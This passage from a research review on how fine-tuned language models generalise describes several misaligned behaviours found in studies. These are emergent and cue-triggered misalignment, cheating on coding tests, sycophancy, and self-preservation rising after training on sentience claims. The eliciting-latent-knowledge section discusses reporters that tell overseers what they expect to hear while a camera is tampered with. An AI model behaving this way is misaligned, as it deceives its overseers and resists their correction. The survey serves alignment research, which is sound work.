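Marks and colleagues also argue that deep learning favours reusing old mechanisms over building new ones. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. A pretrained model can already simulate characters with many different goals, so adjusting one of those characters is a simple way to fit examples of a helpful assistant. They support this claim about inductive bias mainly with the analogy to evolution.

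Some results fit the account less well. Training on unpopular tastes made models misaligned, although a taste such as liking out-of-tune recorders isn't malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in those answers, but they offered that explanation after seeing the result. In another case, the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user was about to report a coin toss. Heads meant the model would get a probability problem, which it tends to choose when offered a choice of tasks, and tails meant it would be asked to help poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained version usually gave the two about equal probability.

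Marks and colleagues think their account can accommodate this, for instance if the Assistant's traits leak into the model's other characters. They attribute odd arithmetic mistakes, and the ability of meaningless strings to defeat safety training, to failures to simulate the Assistant properly. These explanations may be right, but an account that can explain so many exceptions is hard to test. Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete it is, and that it may become less useful as developers do more training after pretraining. Hunter and colleagues, who measured how training one trait changed others, judged the account "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive.

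### Trading accuracy for simplicity

A mathematical theory of neural networks suggests another reason why training might choose a general rule over a more exact one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply results by the statistician Sumio Watanabe to a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are settings of a network's weights. Suppose two regions of weight settings each contain a good solution. After $n$ examples, the learner prefers the region with the lower value of

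$$n\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss per example and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. Smaller terms are left out.

The second term comes from the amount of space around a solution. With $n$ examples, the learner can hardly distinguish weight settings whose average loss differs by less than about $1/n$. The volume of settings within $1/n$ of the minimum shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus its logarithm gives the term $\lambda \ln n$. If the loss rises as $w^2$, where $w$ is the distance a single weight has moved from the solution, these settings span a width proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If it rises as $w^4$, the basin is flatter and the width is proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Flatter solutions therefore have a smaller $\lambda$ and count as simpler.

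Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, and a $\lambda$ that is lower by 5. At $n = 1{,}000$, the simple solution's penalty for extra loss is $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$, while the complex solution's penalty for extra complexity is $5 \ln 1{,}000 \approx 34.5$. The simple solution is more probable, by odds of tens of billions to one. At $n = 10{,}000$ the penalties are 100 and about 46, so the complex solution is more probable. The two are equally probable at about 4,200 examples.

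Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a case where developers want the complex solution. A company might write thousands of pages describing good behaviour, and its training data might fit that behaviour better than any alternative. The model could still learn a shortcut that follows the specification on most of the examples, if the shortcut were simple enough and the data were limited.

When a model is fine-tuned on insecure code, general malice and a narrower rule may fit the training data equally well. The loss terms then cancel, and the theory favours the simpler rule, the one with the lower $\lambda$, by a margin that grows with $\ln n$. This would explain emergent misalignment if general malice had the lower $\lambda$, but *You Are What You Eat* does not measure $\lambda$ for either rule.

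The formula is an established result about Bayesian learners under certain technical conditions, but networks learn by gradient descent, which doesn't necessarily find the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment, by Carroll and colleagues, in which small transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated $\lambda$, then moved to a memorising one with a higher estimate. This is what the theory would predict if more training steps act like more data. The result is encouraging, but the transformers were not language models.

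The formula's two main terms leave out the prior, because its effect does not grow with $n$ as long as the prior doesn't rule a solution out. This is awkward for studying fine-tuning, which often uses only a few thousand examples. The starting weights may matter a great deal at that scale.

### When a behaviour stays in its context

Fine-tuning does not always have broad effects. Developers usually attach the same system prompt (a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant") to every training example. The new behaviour sometimes appears only under that prompt and sometimes appears whatever the prompt. When OpenAI used a "nerdy" persona prompt and rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures, the chatbot started mentioning goblins under other prompts too.

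Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that all of a model's personas share a default persona, the character it adopts without special instructions. Training that changes the default should spread to the others, while changes to a local persona, tied to one prompt, should stay with that prompt. In a preliminary test, they fine-tuned a small model to comply with harmful requests, using no system prompt. When they prompted it to refuse, it still complied 26.2% of the time, while the original model never complied under the same prompt.

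The main test used 120 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. Narrowness was defined as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before fine-tuning, the narrower the generalisation tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

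A later experiment changed the distance directly by training a model to respond under a playful prompt as it did by default, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Fine-tuning under the playful prompt then generalised more broadly. Narrowness fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero for cheating and from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Matching the playful prompt to three other personas moved it less far and had smaller effects. Distance from the default clearly matters, but the goblin result suggests it isn't the only influence.

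### Inoculation prompting

A developer who expects an unwanted generalisation can try to prevent it. Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning intervenes on the model's internal activations during training. Tan and colleagues' inoculation prompting needs no access to the model's internals. They preface the training examples with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt when people use the model.

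The first test used a dataset of mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. Similarly, training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment for all three datasets tested, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

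Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the training answers less surprising. In a simple model that chooses between two answers, each training example raises the right answer's score by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.9 with it, $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training changes the model much less. On the persona account, the prompt works because an evil answer to a request for evil is not evidence about the Assistant's own character.

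The content of the prompt matters, as both explanations predict. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Results were weaker with a second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals. Small changes in wording can also matter. Prompts that mentioned "malice" worked better than those mentioning only being "evil".

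### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues show that inoculation, and two simpler remedies, often leave the misalignment in place but make it depend on a cue. One of the simpler remedies is to mix the bad examples with good ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, and asked the models open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

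| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Ordinary questions | With the Python prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misalignment. After training on a mixture of good recipes and poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o answered ordinary questions well. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about making a quick buck specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The good recipes had trained the model to treat contexts involving fish or the sea differently from others, but the bad behaviour still spread widely within those contexts.

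The other simple remedy, training on good examples afterwards, worked better. After 10,000 chat examples, a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions with the Python prompt, and to almost none without it.

Inoculated models had more surprising triggers. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the prompt "malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. Dubiński and colleagues also inoculated models against the Hitler persona with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they nearly always did with the training prompt. The claim was also common under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected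 characters". Results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt had far fewer triggers.

These results suggest that the models had learned to respond partly to the form of the prompt regardless of its meaning, which neither explanation of inoculation predicts. A developer therefore can't list the dangerous prompts by thinking about which ones ask for bad behaviour. Even the GPT-4.1 control models trained on insecure code for teaching, which had seemed safe, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions were framed as class material. GPT-4o models trained on the same data did so only 0.3% of the time.

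Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it generates itself. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. When they used the same prompt after training, 11.6% of its answers to the open questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any visible effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

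Later methods try to control the spread more precisely. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends using the inoculation prompt only for examples that contain the unwanted trait, and giving clean examples varied prompts that don't ask for the trait. In all of its experiments with harmful advice, this led to less emergent misalignment than inoculating every example, but developers must be able to tell the two kinds of example apart. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation between pretraining and fine-tuning, and uses a special tag to mark a context whose bad behaviour should not spread. In tests with risky advice written in German or in the style of Shakespeare, the tag suppressed the spread of misalignment but the language or style still spread, and ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed misalignment better.

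Zhao and colleagues instead add a penalty during training that keeps a chosen reference persona close to its original behaviour. In reinforcement learning on a task where models could cheat, this reduced cheating from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the models kept their gains in accuracy. Most of the other remedies had a much smaller effect. But some of the prompts that set off the inoculated models looked harmless, so a low rate on a chosen list of prompts is weaker evidence than it appears.

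## Can anyone forecast how a model will generalise?

Forecasters can, to a limited extent, predict how a model will generalise. They can often tell which way fine-tuning will shift a model's other traits. The best forecasts so far are based on records of how similar models changed when trained in the same way. Forecasts based on theories of how models learn have mostly been worse. People without such records tend to assume that a model generalises as a person would.

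A forecaster can rely on past runs without knowing why they turned out as they did. Someone who had watched ten learners from the block workshop call a blue sphere stable could guess that the eleventh would too. Those runs would not show how the learners would judge a red cube, but someone who knew that they sorted blocks by colour could predict that they would call it unstable. Understanding the bias is therefore most useful where past runs give no guidance. Brown and Young's maze model made some progress on such cases, because it predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two stages from that of agents trained in one.

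### Twenty-four traits in three models

Hunter and colleagues compared several kinds of forecast on the same experiments. They raised each of 24 propensities in turn, such as cooperation, power-seeking and sycophancy, and measured how the other 23 changed, an effect they call spillover. They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which has had no training as an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

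The researchers tried to raise traits in four ways: asking for the trait in a system prompt, putting eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on 50 such answers (supervised fine-tuning), and using reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Not every method could be used on every model, since a base model has no system prompt. They excluded the 24 of 240 runs that failed to raise the intended trait noticeably.

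Another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, gave each answer a score $s$ from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. A move from 98 to 99 may mean more than a move from 50 to 51, so the researchers converted the scores to

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{s+0.5}{101}$$

A score of 50 becomes 0, a score of 90 becomes 2.15 and a score of 99 becomes 4.19, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90. Spillover is the change in the average of these values over a trait's test questions, divided by the standard deviation of the values across questions and versions of the model. If the standard deviation were 2, a spillover of 1.10 would move an answer from a score of 50 to about 90.

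They judged each forecast by its rank correlation with the outcome. This compares the order in which a forecast ranks the changes, from largest fall to largest rise, with the order of the measured changes. It is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated, and it ignores whether the forecast got the sizes right. These are the results for supervised fine-tuning:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
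|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' own predictions | about 0.24 |
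| The reverse experiment (the effect of B on A, to predict A on B) | 0.18 |

Example answers in the prompt predicted fine-tuning well for the base model, at 0.67, but poorly for its assistant version, at 0.16.

The best forecast relies entirely on similar runs, but a rank correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation in the ranks. Some of that correlation may also come from the data rather than from a bias the models share. All three models trained on demonstrations of the same traits, and Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that no set of answers shows one trait alone. If the demonstrations of cooperation also sounded stern, every model could learn sternness directly from them.

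Claude made its predictions without seeing any results, though it could read the test questions and scoring rules. In some versions of the task it was given a theory to reason from. One theory was that training picks up the simplest feature that fits the data, and another was the persona account from the previous section. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly did better than telling Claude to use any method it liked. Three runs with that same instruction ranged from 0.29 to 0.35, so many of the differences between theories could be noise.

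### Drift

Drift is the change a model tends to undergo regardless of which trait it is trained on. For example, to forecast how training for cooperation will affect punitiveness, we average the effects on punitiveness of training the same model for each of the other 22 traits. Forecasts made this way don't use the trait being trained, but they did much better than Claude's, even though Claude was told the trait and could reason about it.

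Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the training that made a model an assistant. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B on average claimed sentience more often, complied with more harmful requests and showed less care for the user. Across the 24 traits, its changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant, so it was moving back towards the base model. The correlation was still 0.72 after they adjusted for the general tendency of scores to move towards the middle of the scale.

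Changes inside a network are consistent with this. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers fine-tuned a small base model on 24 traits and measured how each run shifted its internal activity on neutral prompts. All the shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, and one shared direction accounted for about half of each shift's length.

Losing assistant training can't be the whole explanation, since a base model has none to lose. Neutral fine-tuning also changed Qwen3.5-9B less than the trait datasets did, raising claims of sentience by 0.15 compared with an average of 0.72. The trait datasets may share a feature that pushes models in the same direction, such as answers that express a trait unusually strongly, whatever the trait is.

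### Harmless training with harmful effects

Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, averaged over the three models. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. Cooperative people are usually kind, so the forecast from human psychology was in the wrong direction for all four changes. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a benign trait on a concerning one. Training for rule-based ethics also raised it, by 0.57.

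Both of the largest effects appeared in all three models, so a developer who had tried the same data on another model would have had some warning. It would have been less useful to work in reverse by training a model to be vengeful, seeing which harmless traits rose with it, and avoiding training for those. With supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training for one trait on another is a poor guide to the effect in the opposite direction. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. The reverse experiment was much more informative with reinforcement learning, where the correlation between effects in the two directions was 0.56.

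*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites work by Jagadeesh and colleagues in which training on specific positive traits led to broadly better behaviour, so the results above don't mean that training for good traits generally backfires.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. In the maze experiments, a new random seed could change an agent's preferences. Nobody knows how well one run in this study would predict a repeat, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error a better forecaster could remove. A second language model agreed closely with the judge on 1,200 answers, but the two could make the same mistakes, and people made only spot checks. Some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are also so closely related that predicting one from the other takes little insight into how models generalise.

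### Forecasts from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI system reads a fine-tuning dataset and estimates the probability that training on it would meaningfully increase a given failure, such as deception. Its forecasts were well above chance and beat those of a simple forecaster that was given data on how weaker models behaved after the same training.

This seems to conflict with Hunter and colleagues' finding that other models' results were the best guide. But the two studies tested different predictions, one of whether a failure would increase and the other of how changes in two dozen traits would rank. Weaker models may also be poor stand-ins for stronger ones. A forecaster that reads the training answers can also detect incidental features that a trait's name leaves out.

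Predicting the size of a change is harder. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear in 23.2% of one model's answers after training, but the true figure was 63.4%. The prediction was too low to use as an estimate, but it was still a useful warning, because searching the data for suspicious keywords or meanings had predicted no change at all. On one task, the method took 449 seconds of computing, while fine-tuning took 2,519.

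Background knowledge can make a forecast worse. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested language models on predicting the final loss of other models' training runs from the first part of the loss curve. On 47 fine-tuning runs that went through their data several times, Claude Opus 5 did reasonably well from the curve alone, with a skill score of 0.565. When it was also given a full description of each run, its score fell to 0.007. It then predicted that the loss would fall 2.71 times as far as it did, and nearly all its explanations mentioned memorising or overfitting. In one run, the loss fell from 0.625 to 0.526. Claude predicted 0.535 from the curve alone, but 0.210 when told that the data would be repeated ten times.

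Repeated data do encourage memorising, so Claude had applied a correct general idea far too strongly. The same descriptions slightly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts. Theories of inductive bias may be similarly hard to use, because a forecaster who knows that networks prefer simple functions still has to know how strong that preference is in a particular case.

Training on records of a model's behaviour can also produce better forecasts than general reasoning. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a forecaster trained on the past behaviour of a single small model. It outperformed leading language models without such training at predicting how consistent the small model's answers would be between runs and how they would change when the input changed. This held for a type of fact-checking question that the forecaster had never seen. For entirely different datasets,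 it received some further training.

### Common decisions and rare failures

Forecasts based on understanding a model have worked better for its ordinary decisions after training than for the effects of training. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a model's choices as the result of beliefs that one can infer from its other answers. For highly capable models, the inferred beliefs accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in actions across three domains. Less capable models were much less predictable. An overseer predicting a highly capable model's actions this way would not need to know how training had produced its beliefs.

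Overseers often most want to predict rare failures, but forecasts of these can be far too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast the highest risk of a bad response in larger sets of prompts. For each of the eleven models tested without any special training, the forecast was too low for at least one size of set. The worst underestimate was by a factor of 55 for the smallest Gemma model, 5 for a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and 246 for one with 27 billion, so there was no clear trend with size.

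### Models that predict themselves

In Hunter and colleagues' study, three models predicted whether fine-tuning them on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another. They got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude, which had no information about the particular model.

Models can sometimes describe behaviours they have already learned, but *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable without special training. Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour, which some took as evidence of such access. Others replied that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and that each model is most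 similar to itself.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour is difficult partly because the training changes that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained this way ended up partly describing how it behaved before the training. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models also overestimated which tasks they could solve. All of them remained overconfident after repeated failures, though some Claude models improved substantially.

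### How people extrapolate from a model's answers

Most people who use a model have neither training records nor a theory of its bias, so they see a few answers and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had done on a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

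For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their expectations. BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn to predict which pairs changed people's expectations. Given one pair that had and one that had not, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. It estimated the average probability of a revision at 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

These expectations can make a better model perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, but assume that the second can do all of mathematics because it can do multivariable calculus. If the user then asks the second, more capable model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first is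 asked only arithmetic and makes no mistakes.

To measure this effect, Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with eight models' actual answers, using the score

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $b$ is the person's belief that the answer will be correct, $y$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and $\alpha$ is the weight on recognising a wrong answer in advance. A person who believes an answer is correct with probability $p$ expects to gain $p$ by relying on it and $\alpha(1-p)$ by not doing so, and should therefore rely on it only if $p$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$ that threshold is 50%, and with $\alpha = 99$ it is 99%.

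At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a normalised score of 0.569. At 99%, it had the lowest score of the eight models, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. That difference is small and depends on BERT's estimates of what people would believe, so it is modest evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The individual failures are more striking. For example, after a series of swaps between football players, Llama-2 70B correctly named one player's position, then got an almost identical question about another player wrong.

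People did better at judging other people than at judging language models. In a smaller test on chemistry and logic questions, participants did not know whether a person or an AI had given each answer. The more confident they were about a person's next answer, the more often it was right, but the relationship was much less clear for language models.

### Assuming that AI is like us

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, trace such errors to the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how difficult people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected their predictions of another person's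 success.

People kept making this assumption even after a fair amount of experience. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both sets of problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other. The best policy was therefore to give the first set to people and the second to the AI. But 34% of participants ended up giving everything to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

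People make the same kind of mistake about an AI's preferences. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked participants to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Each person's predictions also leaned towards their own choices. In their model of this, a person predicts that the AI will choose

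$$\rho\,a + (1-\rho)\,\bar{a} + r\,b$$

where $a$ is the person's own choice, $\bar{a}$ the average human choice and $b$ the amount by which the AI's choice really differs from that average. An accurate predictor has $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$. Suppose people invest 50 dollars on average and the AI invests 80, so $b = 30$. A person who would invest 40, with $\rho = 0.3$ and $r = 0.2$, predicts $12 + 35 + 6 = 53$, which is far from 80.

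Participants with more experience of generative AI did not predict its choices more accurately. The model also implies that a better-aligned AI can leave such people worse off, because they may then hand over decisions they should still make themselves.

The systems in these experiments are old, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. But He and colleagues argue that people will probably keep projecting their own choices onto AI, because this tendency does not depend on what the AI does. Differences in generalisation have also persisted. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people could extend a pattern based purely on grammatical form, while language models did consistently worse on passive sentences than on active ones. People who extrapolate from a few answers apply their own inductive bias, so their forecasts work best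 for learners that share it.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers who can inspect a model's internals might use its mechanism, instead of its behaviour, to forecast how it will generalise. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried this with image classifiers in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*. A circuit is the small part of a network that is mostly responsible for a particular output, such as recognising dogs. If a network uses much the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs and in paintings, it has perhaps learned something about dogs that will also hold for cartoons.

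Their score compares the circuits that a network uses in two kinds of image. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class $i$ in one kind and the circuit for class $j$ in the other, and there are $c$ classes, the score is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}$$

If a network's circuits have an average similarity of 0.9 within the same class and 0.3 between different classes, the network scores 0.6. The score falls if the dog circuit changes between photographs and paintings, or if the circuits for dogs and horses become more alike.

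The researchers calculated this score for 48 classifiers on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each time, they left out one kind of image and used the score to predict which classifiers would be most accurate on it. The score's rank correlation with that accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images of the familiar kinds and 0.58 for a common measure of similarity in a network's internal activity. On two harder collections, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79.

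A rival circuit-based method reached a correlation of 0.98 on PACS, but it requires examples of the new kind of image. Banerjee and colleagues say their score uses only a model's weights, but they also need images of several familiar kinds to find and compare the circuits. With images of only one kind, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Their proof that the score ranks classifiers correctly assumes that more accurate classifiers have higher scores, which they checked on their test collections but did not prove.

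Using this method is closer to understanding a network than forecasting from past runs is, because it involves examining how the network reaches its answers. But the method predicts only how often a classifier will be right. For the block learner, an overseer might learn from a low score to expect mistakes outside the workshop, but not that the learner would call a blue sphere stable. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models, whose behaviour doesn't divide into a fixed list of classes.

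## Can supervision carry over to cases the supervisor cannot check?

Supervision can carry over to cases the supervisor cannot check, but only if the learner's inductive bias favours the intended rule over others that fit the same labels. People can label only the cases they can judge. A system trained on those labels might learn to give correct answers, or to give answers that people would believe. These two rules differ only where people are mistaken. Researchers could compare the forecasts in the previous section with what happened after training, but overseers cannot make that comparison when a system does work that nobody can evaluate.

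In experiments, language models often generalise well from weak labels or from labels on easy examples. They do worse when another feature of the data is more prominent to them than the truth.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's view and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, so the video would look fine even if a thief took the diamond.

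To predict that video reliably, the predictor would have to represent the tampering internally. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows", but they describe a clear case in which a model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while answering that the event did not happen.

The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People label the scenes they understand and hope that the reporter generalises to the rest. Two different reporters would fit those labels perfectly. A direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the diamond into an answer, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the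 actions. Both answer "yes" when the diamond is in plain view and "no" when a thief carries it past the camera. If a thief takes it while a picture of the diamond blocks the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

Labelling errors make this problem worse. If the person labelling a training scene mistakes a fake diamond for a real one, the simulator reproduces the wrong label and so fits the data better than the translator does.

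Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who operates the vault and tampers with the camera can correctly label scenes that would fool an observer. Such labels rule out a reporter that simulates a careless observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people about further tricks, but training might still give the predictor some knowledge more efficiently than people could acquire it with any amount of help. Christiano and colleagues therefore also looked for ways to change the inductive bias.

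### Penalties on the wrong reporter

Each proposal from Christiano and colleagues adds a penalty to the training loss, so that training should favour the reporter with the lower penalty. They reject a proposal if they can describe any coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it would favour the simulator. Their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it would fail in practice.

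A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because a simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while a translator only has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones. However, the translator may grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the human model. In an invented example, a simulator might always take 10 million bits, while a translator might take 1 million for a predictor that represents solid objects but 100 million for one that represents individual atoms.

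**Computation time.** The simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion, while the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But if the training questions need little reasoning, simulating a person may take less computation than reading the relevant parts of a very large predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive, because a dataset with hard enough questions might still give the translator an advantage.

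One could penalise reporters that depend on results the predictor computes late. The predicted video is the last thing it computes, and a simulator seems to need the finished video, whereas a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera perfectly and only later decides whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the predictor has not yet worked out whether it is. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as the predictor finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so would finish sooner than an honest one.

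A translator depends on the details of one predictor, but a simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Penalising this versatility would count against a simulator unless it tested which predictor it was attached to and gave nonsense answers for all others. The test would add little to the simulator if the predictor had a short description, such as a few physical laws applied to a huge number of atoms.

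A simulator might report tampering in one scene and deny it in a nearly identical scene where the tampering is harder to see. People could penalise such inconsistencies, but a reporter might then learn to give whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. This could again be easier than translation when the predictor is large enough, though Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

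Several of these counterexamples rely on the fact that translation can become more demanding as the system grows, while simulating people does not. A penalty that works on a small model might therefore stop working on a larger one. Christiano nonetheless put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

Experiments on existing models are more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It then used linear probes, which predict an answer from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. Translation seems to have been simple there, but people already knew the answers, so the experiment didn't test a predictor whose concepts people lack.

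### Weak models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study the problem with models whose answers people could still check. They replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. First they fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, making some mistakes. Then they fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, and treated its performance as the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

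$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

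| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
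| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the responses, without the preferences |

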